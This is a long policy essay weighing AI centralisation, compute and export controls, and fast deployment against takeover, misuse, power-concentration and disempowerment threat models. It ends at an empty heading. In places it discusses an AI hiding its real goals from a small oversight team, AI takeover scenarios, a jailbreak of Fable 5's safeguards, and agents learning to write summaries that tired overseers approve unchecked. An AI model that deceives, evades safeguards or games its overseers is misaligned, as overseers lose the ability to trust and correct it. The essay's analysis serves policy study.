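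Centralising could also either strengthen or weaken information security. One project has fewer systems to protect and would get the government's best defences. But it is also a more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. A big enough project would also have more staff and buildings to watch than several small ones. Forethought suggests that the effect depends on the thief. China has the skill to steal the model weights and would have a stronger motive, while a less capable group might fail. Centralising is therefore more likely to keep weights from terrorists than from Beijing, which is a gain under the misuse threat model. That gain has shrunk since 2024, because criminals can now download models like Kimi K3.1 Pro, and merging American projects would not stop China from releasing more of them.

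Hadshar and Davidson are most confident that a single project would increase power concentration. No competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose a secret loyalty. The project would have no commercial need to sell its best systems, so the gap between insiders and everyone else would widen. It would also work more closely with the White House, since there is only one president, and the state and the developer would be less able to check each other. The size of the increase is uncertain, because power may concentrate even without a single project if a few companies pull far ahead.

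They find it "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad overall, but their best guess is that it would do net harm by concentrating power. They don't accept that a single project is inevitable. Rising training costs favour fewer projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second project can still pay for itself.

### How the estimate of takeover risk changes the sign

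Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge is lower than many other estimates. Critics replying to the note objected that its conclusion depends on this figure. A would-be dictator needs AI that obeys him, and if the AI takes control instead, it no longer matters how many people shared power beforehand.

Some invented numbers show how far the objection goes. Write *T* for the chance of an AI takeover with several projects. Suppose that if no takeover happens, the chance of a lasting human dictatorship is 5% with several projects and 10% with one. Suppose also that having one project cuts the chance of takeover by a fifth. The chance of one catastrophe or the other is then

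Several projects: *T* + 0.05(1 − *T*)

One project: 0.8*T* + 0.10(1 − 0.8*T*)

Several projects are safer than one if the takeover risk (*T*) is below about 22%, and one is safer above that. When *T* is 10%, the total risk is 14.5% with several projects and 17.2% with one. When *T* is 40%, it is 43% with several and 38.8% with one. These totals treat both catastrophes as equally bad, which is disputed.

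The break-even probability also depends heavily on how much one project would reduce the risk of takeover:

| Cut in takeover risk from having one project | Takeover risk above which one project is better |
|---|---|
| Half | 10% |
| A fifth | 22% |
| A twentieth | 53% |
| None | Never |

A high estimate of takeover risk is not enough to justify centralising. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to make little difference to takeover risk, mainly because they think China would speed up in response. Someone who puts the risk at 50% but agrees with them about China should still oppose centralising. If centralising intensified the race with China enough to make takeover more likely, a higher estimate of the risk would strengthen the case against centralising.

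However, there are good reasons to expect a single project to greatly reduce the risk of misaligned AGI. Each project that builds AGI is another chance to build a misaligned one. If five projects each have an independent 5% chance of a fatal mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is about 23%. The chance is lower if all five use the same methods, since they would tend to fail or succeed together. But a single careless developer could be enough to cause a disaster, and a careful one can do little to prevent it.

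A merger would also let the United States use its whole lead over China for testing. Separate companies can't do this if they are only a few weeks apart, because any company that stopped for three months would lose its place to a domestic rival, even if China were much further behind. The national lead may be short, since Raschka's comparison put the best Chinese open model only 93 days behind the closed frontier in December 2026, but pooling chips might extend it.

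Better security would also protect the lead. If five companies hold models of similar ability, a thief needs to break into only the least secure company. Hadshar and Davidson reply that the government could impose strict security on all five, though they say they are not experts on this. Under the fast-takeoff threat model, even bureaucratic delay could be an advantage, provided that China does not catch up in the meantime.

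Together, these arguments make a single project attractive to someone who thinks takeover is likely, takeoff will be fast and China can't respond quickly. They are much less persuasive to someone who thinks China might be able to.

### Secrecy

A project created to keep model weights from China would probably keep much else secret too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in AI Futures' *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that this secrecy would increase the risks of both an AI takeover and a power grab.

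He expects the leaders of an AGI project to hide its progress while they use the system to automate their research, because they would fear competitors and a public backlash. A few dozen people would have to find out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. They would be in a hurry and AI would be doing much of the work, so they could easily fail to notice if the system was hiding its real goals.

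If the system turned out to be aligned, the same small group would have unprecedented power. Kokotajlo thinks even well-meaning leaders might be tempted to keep that power, for instance because they feared being put on trial for risks they had taken. He expects them to bring in the president early. A president who knows nothing might shut the project down when a whistleblower comes forward, but one who is already involved will see the whistleblower as a traitor.

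Kokotajlo used to think openness was worse because it would provoke rivals to race. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that Chinese intelligence will find out what is happening. The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but failed to hide it from Stalin.

His remedy is to keep the weights secret but publish what the systems can do. Developers would report their best internal test results, publish their reasons for thinking the system is safe, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access. He thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking for misalignment.

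This is an argument against secrecy, and a private company can be as secretive as a government. A national project could in principle follow all of Kokotajlo's advice. In practice, a project that presents itself as a weapons programme will have many security rules to keep out spies, and those rules will also keep out critics.

An opponent of centralisation can't easily use both Kokotajlo's and Forethought's arguments at full strength. If rivals are already racing as hard as they can, a merger can't make China race much harder, which weakens Forethought's main reason for doubting the safety benefit. If China could race harder, openness about American progress could also provoke it to do so.

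### The nationalisation debate of 2026

The politics of nationalisation don't follow party lines. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March 2026 that it might be better "if building AGI were a government project", though he did not think nationalisation very likely (Slashdot, *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*). In June David Sacks, until recently the White House's lead adviser on AI, warned against government stakes in AI companies, while President Trump hinted that he liked the idea (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

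The journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), which calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control. A few days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he made clear that the owners should get no compensation and named the Defense Production Act as the means. That law gives the president broad powers over private industry for national defence.

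Ackerman and Forethought both fear concentrated power but reach opposite conclusions, because Ackerman is worried about company executives and Forethought about a project joined to the White House. Nationalisation weakens the executives as possible coup leaders but strengthens the president. Ackerman describes nationalisation as a victory for the people, but the law he would use puts the companies under the president. The version by Schneier and Sanders is safer in this respect because it relies on Congress.

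In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership and "soft" forms of control such as equity stakes, because officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches deserve support. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. His warning that government control endangers speech and freedom fits the power-concentration threat model well. His other main argument, that government control would slow innovation, counts against it if AI is safe but could count in its favor if a fast takeoff is near.

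Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) objects from the left that AI cheapens labour and concentrates power whoever owns it. This is close to the concern about gradual disempowerment, and public ownership only partly addresses it. A national project could slow the replacement of workers and share out the profits, but it could also create the rentier state that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Much depends on whether citizens own a share the government cannot take away or receive a payment it can stop.

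Supporters of a national project often compare it to the Manhattan Project. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, traces the comparison to a congressional advisory commission that in 2024 recommended a similar programme to race for advanced AI, and to the US energy secretary, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She finds nuclear analogies useful as a warning about individuals with enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that eventually harms millions. Nationalising the companies would not remove that problem if it only moved the decision to the president.

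The Manhattan Project is also a poor guide to what merging AI companies would do. It started large-scale work that no American company was doing, so it clearly sped up the bomb. A national AI project would have to combine or close companies that already compete, which might well slow AI development.

### Control without a formal takeover

The policy analyst Anton Leicht thinks the state may gain control without nationalising anything. His *Locked Down* describes an early stage in which officials have no clear legal authority but companies comply, partly because they fear something worse and partly because their own models alarm them. He reports that the administration stopped Anthropic from widening access to a restricted programme and told OpenAI to hold back a series of models. The government's suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 showed companies what might happen if they didn't ask first.

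In the next stage, security agencies see every new model before the public does. They rarely need to forbid a release, because they can delay it by testing for longer. Each restriction responds to a real danger, such as theft or misuse, and part of it usually stays in place afterwards. As more information becomes classified, the agencies can argue that only they know enough to decide. By the late stage, existing laws on exports and defence production would let a president turn a private company into something close to a government body.

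Leicht also expects this control to last. Governments failed to contain earlier technologies such as encryption software, but AI depends on large data centres and scarce chips, and a state can use the best AI to watch for anyone else who tries to build it.

Events since then partly support him. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new federal task force on AI (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026), but Clayton shares the job with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a civilian regulator (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew. The administration has rejected or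 pulled back several of them. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he approves of the government's caution.

The dispute over cryptography research shows how such a regime works. Starting in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The New York Times reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this work and leave any further research to a small team that coordinated with the agency (relayed in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. Officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the results.

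On 2 December the government publicly urged organisations to change their encryption. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had restricted access to the findings and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. They announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

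Under the misuse threat model, most of this was sensible because it kept the methods from attackers and gave defenders time to switch to newer encryption. The two companies plan to finish switching by mid-2027. Under the power concentration threat model, it is more worrying. For months, a few companies and officials knew about weaknesses in systems that everybody else relied on, and one of the agencies involved was the NSA, which breaks codes. Nothing suggests that the NSA exploited the weaknesses, but outsiders had no way to check.

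The independent discoveries support both sides of the argument about centralisation. They suggest that the leading companies are too close together for one to gain much by stopping alone. But they also made the weaknesses harder to hide, because neither company nor the NSA could count on the others to stay silent. In a single project, one chain of command would have decided whether to warn anyone.

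Informal control provides some protection against misuse, but it leaves the companies racing and concentrates power in the executive. Leicht proposes keeping civilian agencies involved, passing a law soon, protecting whistleblowers and building up outside evaluators who are better at testing models than the NSA. He concedes that none of these would stop a government determined to get around them.

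### Would the safeguards last?

Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad single project matters more than the choice between one project and several. A good project might only train models and test their safety, while many private companies adapted and sold near-frontier models. The law could also forbid the project from lobbying, buying media companies or earning its own money.

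Safeguards like these could make one project the better choice. If they held the chance of dictatorship under one project to 6% instead of 10% in the worked example above, one project would be better whenever the risk of takeover was above about 5%, compared with 22% before. Even some people who share Forethought's low estimate could then support one project.

A national project with a monopoly could abandon its checks. Competing companies sell good models because they would otherwise lose customers, but a single project would do so only because a rule required it. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power, and say they had seen no plan that came close to answering this.

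A safeguard is more likely to last if outsiders hold something that the project can't take back, such as model weights on their own machines. Market access through an online service doesn't qualify, because the project can switch it off. Forethought suggests making a dominant company sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best model, and a national project could sell weights in the same way. But the weights could then be stolen from any recipient, so this would give up some of the security that justified the merger.

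Legislative oversight depends on control of funding and access to information. Congress can threaten to cut off a project that needs funding every year, but not one that supports itself through sales. Congress also needs inspectors who understand the models and can examine unreleased ones, or it will know as little as it did about the Manhattan Project. Leicht points out that laws passed in a crisis tend to give the executive more power, citing the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001.

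Having several customers also helps because if hospitals, state governments and allied countries use the same models as the army, more people will notice when the project withholds something or a model behaves strangely. These customers could warn others, but they couldn't switch to another supplier.

A multinational project could have stronger safeguards, because no single president could repeal its rules. Member countries would need to keep some of the chips and data centres on their own territory, since a host government could otherwise seize everything in a day. Negotiating this would probably take years. A government that rushes to create a national project after an attack or a Chinese breakthrough is likely to leave most of these safeguards for later, when the project may be strong enough to refuse them.

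## Should computing power be restricted to a few holders?

A government can control AI companies without owning them if it controls the chips they need. Algorithms and data are harder to restrict because they can be copied and sent online, and researchers can move abroad. Chips are easier to restrict because they have to be made, shipped, housed and powered, and few companies can make the best ones. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that Epoch AI estimated the world's AI compute from the chips of five companies: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. By January 2026 the total exceeded the computing power of 15 million Nvidia H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City uses.

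The largest sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has the computing power of 700,000 H100s, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. It also reports that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle already held about 71% of the world's AI compute between them at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That was slower than in 2023, when it grew sixfold.

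*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares chips to uranium. States that secured uranium could enforce rules, negotiate treaties and limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The comparison works well for supply but less well for use. The same chip can serve a hospital or a weapons laboratory, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given AI capability, while a bomb still takes about as much uranium as it used to.

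### Four policies

"Compute governance" can refer to at least four policies. One is export controls, which forbid companies from selling chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries without a licence. They restrict foreign buyers but not domestic developers.

Reporting and licensing rules for large training runs apply to domestic developers too. Under a reporting rule, developers only have to notify the government of a planned run, while under a licensing rule the government can also refuse it. The rules apply to runs that exceed a set number of arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act set a lower threshold, 10^25, for extra duties. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations.

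Monitoring built into a chip can verify its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't speed it up. If a chip sold to Malaysia were in Beijing, a server in Kuala Lumpur would wait at least 43 milliseconds for the reply. This check doesn't show what the chip is computing. More intrusive designs could record the chip's computations or stop it from running without fresh permission.

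The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require such a check on exported chips. The industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's own representatives told him the check was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The bill may still achieve little. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, notes that the Commerce Department could accept "periodic" inspections instead of location signals. An owner who knows when the inspector is coming can move chips beforehand. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits to prevent this kind of evasion.

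Public provision works in the opposite direction from the other three. The government pays for compute and gives it to universities and small firms. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's note on a single project, said in an 80,000 Hours interview that wider access to compute would narrow the gap in ability between the most powerful organisations and everyone else. She also wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have frontier AI, so that the executive is not the only one with it.

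| Policy | Fast takeoff | Misuse | Power concentration | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Unclear: a longer lead allows caution, but rivals may race harder | Slightly better: fewer strong models beyond the exporter's law | Depends on whose power | Little effect at home |
| Reporting of large runs | Better: gives officials warning | Slightly better: testers know what is coming | Better: exposes secret projects | Little effect |
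| Licensing of large runs | Better: officials can stop a run | Better, until algorithms improve | Worse: officials choose who may compete | Slightly better, if it slows the replacement of workers |
| Location checks in chips | Better: helps to verify a pause | Slightly better: hinders smuggling | Little effect at home | Little effect |
| Remote permission to run | Better: can enforce a pause | Better: can cut off abusers | Worse: whoever grants permission controls every user | Unclear: depends on who grants permission |
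| Public compute | Unclear: helps safety research and rival developers | Slightly worse: more users to vet | Better: more people can check the leaders | Slightly better: spreads some control |

Reporting and licensing rules for training runs can miss research that drives a fast takeoff. Automated AI research would consist partly of many small experiments and of running the AI researchers themselves, and none of this would have to exceed the compute threshold for a single run. A rule aimed at fast takeoff would have to cover the total compute a company uses for AI research.

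Public compute looks the most attractive of the options in the table, but it would have to be very large to change the balance of power. A public cluster of 10,000 H100s would have had less than a thousandth of the world's total computing power in January 2026. Its memory could hold more than 500 copies of Kimi K3, so academics and auditors could use it to study open models in depth, but they could not train a model to rival those at the frontier.

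### American export rules in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights. The Trump administration declined to enforce it. In January 2026 it began considering licences for Nvidia's powerful H200 chip case by case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers and put a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

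Beijing then held back approval for large-scale imports, leaving about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so this stock had nearly as much computing power as the New Carlisle site. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October but has since stopped shipping them, without giving a reason.

A Chinese company could still rent American chips abroad. On 19 November the Commerce Department introduced a rule to close this route. Its export-control bureau, BIS (2026), describes the rule as matching the limits on remote access to those on shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide companies headquartered in China with compute above 12 million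 units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts for roughly 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, these would take around fifty years to do the computation used to train Grok 4. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model.

The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule. It also added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The government fears that chips sent to these countries will be passed on to China.

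Congress wants to go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leaders had agreed by 4 December to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

### Amodei's case for the controls

Amodei's main fear is an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI, so in the July statement that Anthropic published he opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. He argues that models improve predictably with the compute that goes into them, and that China can make only a limited number of advanced chips. He concludes that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that controls are "the most efficient and direct way" to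 stop it from gaining lasting superiority. Controls would also leave fewer strong models beyond the reach of American law, which helps a little against misuse.

This argument is good if the decisive period comes soon. It weakens with time, because China can build up its own chip industry, and the controls give it a reason to. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that domestic chips were already taking over the Chinese market when the first H200s arrived in August. Beijing's limits on imports suggest that it will accept less compute now in return for independence later. That may be a serious mistake if transformative AI is two years away, but if it is fifteen years away, the controls may have helped make China a strong competitor, which they were meant to prevent.

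The controls are also much better suited to stopping a government from dominating other countries than to stopping it from repressing its own citizens. Dominating other countries requires better AI than they have, but Chinese companies can already train models good enough for domestic surveillance.

### Whose power?

Someone who fears power concentration in the United States can accept all of Amodei's facts and still oppose the controls, which are meant to widen one country's lead. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule because it "will help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). If the fear is of a president or the heads of a few AI companies, a bigger lead makes those people more powerful. The controls also weaken the Chinese developers whose open models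 give everybody else an alternative.

Export licensing also ties companies more closely to the government. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for months before the H200 rules changed, and the tariff gives the Treasury income from the permitted sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the licensing bureau, pressed staff to speed up the approvals. A company whose biggest sales depend on an official's decision has a reason to do that official favours, though none of this amounts to a coup.

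The November rule also benefits American companies. Buyers in the five newly restricted countries need a licence unless they or their parent company are headquartered in the United States and they meet certain conditions. A Brazilian cloud company therefore needs a licence in Brazil that Amazon or Microsoft may not need. The exemption makes sense as a way to prevent smuggling, since American companies are easier to supervise, but it favours the firms that already hold most of the world's compute.

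Two people who both worry about power concentration, and who agree on the total risk, should sometimes vote on opposite sides of export controls. Suppose, using invented numbers, that controls halve the chance that Beijing gains lasting dominance and raise by half the chance that a group in the United States does. One person puts these chances at 6% and 3% without controls. Controls would change them to 3% and 4.5%, lowering the total from 9% to 7.5%. Another person starts from 3% and 6%. Controls would change these to 1.5% and 9%, raising the total from 9% to 10.5%.

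An expected-value sum that includes power concentration needs a separate entry for each group that might take control, because a policy that weakens one group can strengthen another. How people judge these outcomes also depends on where they live. An Indonesian may see little difference between depending on Washington and depending on Beijing, and may care most about whether there are two suppliers.

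### Racing and deterrence

Export controls can slow a race or speed it up. As with a national project, a longer lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to pause, and the weaker side may work harder to catch up. Beijing denounced the congressional measures in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If China responds by spending heavily on chips and taking fewer safety precautions, controls could raise the risk of an AI takeover even while they delay China.

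Hendrycks and his co-authors, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, doubt that any state could safely pursue a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. A country that tries to build it before its rivals may lose control of the system, which would endanger every country, or keep control and be able to dictate terms to the rest. Rivals lose either way, so they have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, by hacking the data centre to spoil a training run or by bombing it.

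Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already roughly describes relations between the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, they propose that rival states agree in advance which steps would provoke which response, place data centres far from cities, and let each other see enough of the centres to know what is happening there. They prefer this balance to an American monopoly because each side would be afraid to start a reckless programme. They fear that without such a restraint, officials might accept a risk of losing control above 10% rather than fall behind. For comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

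Hendrycks and colleagues still want tight control of chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states. They dismiss the argument that export controls concentrate power as part of a "hands-off" strategy that would sell chips to anyone. This overlooks that their case against a monopoly depends on how threatening a large lead looks to the country that is behind. If export controls put China far enough behind, they would make the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect more likely. Their position and Amodei's are compatible only while the American lead is large enough to deter China but small enough not to frighten it, and nobody knows whether such a range exists.

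Deterrence has other weaknesses. AI research is automated gradually, with no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch, so it is unclear when a rival should strike. A takeoff lasting a few months might be nearly over before spies understood it. A strike on a data centre could also start a war. A balance of power between the United States and China would not protect the citizens of either country if their own leaders used AI against them.

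### How compute control could fail

Chip smuggling, which Amodei calls "rampant", matters most for small users. A developer that needs hundreds of thousands of chips in one place would struggle to smuggle that many unnoticed, but a criminal group needs far fewer. Eighteen H100s can hold the weights of Kimi K3, and the group could rent them. Once a dangerous model's weights are public, controlling compute provides very little protection against misuse.

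Better algorithms also undermine compute controls, though the controls can preserve a country's lead over a rival for much longer than they can keep a particular ability out of reach. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Training also becomes more efficient. If a dangerous model takes 150,000 H100s to train today and efficiency triples every year, the same model would take about 17,000 chips in two years and fewer than 2,000 in four. A limit that works against terrorists today would therefore stop working within a few years, unless governments kept lowering it until it covered ordinary businesses. But a country with ten times as many chips as its rival keeps that advantage if both adopt the same improvements.

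Distillation lets a developer with few chips benefit from the work of one with many. The first developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions, often through accounts that hide who is asking, and trains its own model on the answers. This takes much less compute than training from scratch, because the stronger model's owner has already done the computing needed to find good answers. Amodei says distillation lets Chinese companies get within a few months of the American frontier and so partly evade the chip controls. He does not think it lets them overtake the frontier, since they are copying a model that already exists.

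If AI advances steadily, a lag of only a few months means the export controls have fallen slightly short, but in a fast takeoff that lag could still leave the follower too far behind to catch up. The surest defence against distillation is for a company to keep its best model to itself, so that others can't train on its answers. That would make the export controls work better against China, but it would also give the company's leaders exclusive access to the model, which makes a coup at home easier.

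## Should powerful models be deployed quickly and widely?

A company that keeps its best model to itself protects the model from distillation, but also decides who benefits from it. The company could instead sell access to everyone soon after training, through a service it can monitor and switch off. Staged release is a compromise in which selected users or agencies get a model before the public does.

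Release is different from adoption. A developer can release a model to the public in a day, but a hospital or a tax office takes months or years to hand work over to it, and may find that work much harder to take back.

### The case for speed

Public use reveals problems that private testing misses. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, government testers and outside firms spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of its Fable 5 model before the launch on 9 June 2026. Three days later, American officials had a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around the safeguards.

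Voters learn from contact with AI too. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, predicts a more extreme and chaotic political reaction if people discover what AI can do and lose their jobs to it within one election cycle. The series compares this to Russia's sudden move to a market economy, when a few oligarchs quickly took over the country's resources.

Early release also gives defenders better tools and keeps the public's AI close to what laboratories have internally. Under the power concentration threat model, this small gap makes it harder to stage a coup using AI that nobody else has. Under fast takeoff, it means legislators and outside scientists have seen something close to the systems they may have to stop. Drago and Laine add that a rogue AI would find it harder to take over a world in which many others have strong AI. They accept that this argument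 fails if the AI improves itself extremely fast, because nobody else's model would keep up.

Serving customers also uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. Drago and Laine suggest that the profit motive might lead laboratories to use scarce computing power to serve customers before using it to automate AI research.

### The case against speed

That last benefit is probably temporary, because laboratories can use the revenue to buy more chips. A successful product may slow a laboratory's research this month and speed it up next year. Whether fast deployment makes a fast takeoff more or less likely therefore depends partly on how soon the takeoff would come.

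Attackers gain from a wide release as well. Filters on a monitored service stop many of them, but Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, techniques for getting past its safeguards. Attackers can also start using a model on the day of release, while many defenders can't. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* collects comments from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. One researcher, Jam Kraprayoon, points out that a hospital with a tight budget and a small security team won't become safer just by getting access to a powerful model.

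Fast deployment also encourages institutions to give up skills they may need later. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to begin before AI can do the work, because firms and students stop investing in a skill once they think AI will soon take it over. The resulting shortage of trained people gives employers another reason to automate. A company can withdraw a model much faster than its customers can train replacement staff.

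### Limits or diffusion?

People who fear gradual disempowerment disagree about what to do. Kulveit and colleagues want to limit how much influence AI systems accumulate. They suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and keep AI out of some markets, and progressive taxes on AI revenue to help pay for human participation in important sectors. They expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps. Each one gives up something valuable, so companies have a reason to evade it, and a country that keeps its limits may fall behind one that drops them.

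Drago and Laine want AI to spread widely. The "intelligence curse" is their term for how states and companies lose their incentive to care about people once AI does the work. They argue that if a government locks AI down for safety, whoever controls it will also control most economic production and won't need anybody else. They call lockdown "the most likely way to trigger the intelligence curse". They don't trust promises that such control would be temporary, and give the example of the Soviet state, which Marxist theory expected to wither away.

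Their alternative is to protect society against attacks with defensive technology and then spread tools that make people more productive. They want small businesses to be able to adapt models to their own knowledge, people to control their own data, and AI to be cheap. A system that cost $20,000 a year would be a bargain for a company replacing a skilled employee but too expensive for most employees to buy themselves.

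Despite this disagreement, both sides would restrict or ban AI ownership of assets, and both want AI delegates that can represent ordinary people's interests to institutions. A government could combine their proposals by letting everyone use strong models while forbidding courts and ministries from letting the models make important decisions.

That combination leaves out ordinary firms. A law firm can use a model to help a junior lawyer do better work or to replace her. When the developer releases the model, it doesn't know which will happen. Wide release protects people's influence only if employers mostly use models to help their workers.

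### Does augmenting people keep them necessary?

Drago and Laine therefore want developers to build AI that complements human labour, as a hammer makes a carpenter's work more valuable, instead of AI that replaces it. In 2025 they could point to Cursor, then the fastest-growing AI start-up, whose coding tool kept the programmer in charge. They also thought long, independent tasks were among the things AI did worst.

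This evidence is now outdated. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, nearly all without human steering.

Leicht, in *The New AI Policy Frontier*, doubts that augmentation will stay competitive. In chess, teams of a person and a program had only a brief advantage over programs playing alone. He also thinks developers prefer to sell complete AI workers, because customers that reorganise around them will find it expensive to switch suppliers. Drago and Laine accept that augmentation is temporary, but want to prolong it so that more people can gain wealth and experience in the AI economy before employers stop needing their labour.

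A more basic objection is that people can lose their influence while they still have the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, erodes the skills oversight requires. The agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can review them, so the overseer approves one request after another and stops reading closely. She also gets less practice at the task itself, so she becomes worse at spotting mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge similarly wrote in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare emergency in which it fails.

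The effect could reinforce itself through training. If a developer treats each approval as a sign of good work, the system learns from a tired overseer's approvals to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking. The overseer then has even less reason to look closely.

Some of the evidence comes from people who use agents. Experienced programmers, for instance, tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code that passes its tests is correct. Much of the rest concerns chatbots, essay writing and older kinds of automation, so it doesn't show how quickly agents would erode professional skill, or whether people would adapt. Mitchell and colleagues answer the hope that people will adapt with two arguments. They say that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing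 faster than people can adjust.

They propose that overseers write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's, and regularly do the task without AI. They also propose that employers plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. All of this takes time, and there is some evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. A firm that adopts these remedies may therefore lose business to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues call the limits they propose stopgaps because of the same competitive pressure.

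The distinction between augmenting and replacing people therefore supports Drago and Laine's argument less than they need it to. It describes how people use a model at a particular time, and a model that assists them today can replace them later without any new release. Kulveit and colleagues list how to tell the two apart as an open research question. Planting errors for overseers to catch is a partial test, because an overseer who misses most of them is no longer contributing much judgement. But a firm that had replaced fifty employees with a model and one excellent overseer could still pass. A better measure would also count how many people the firm still needs.

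### Restricted access in 2026

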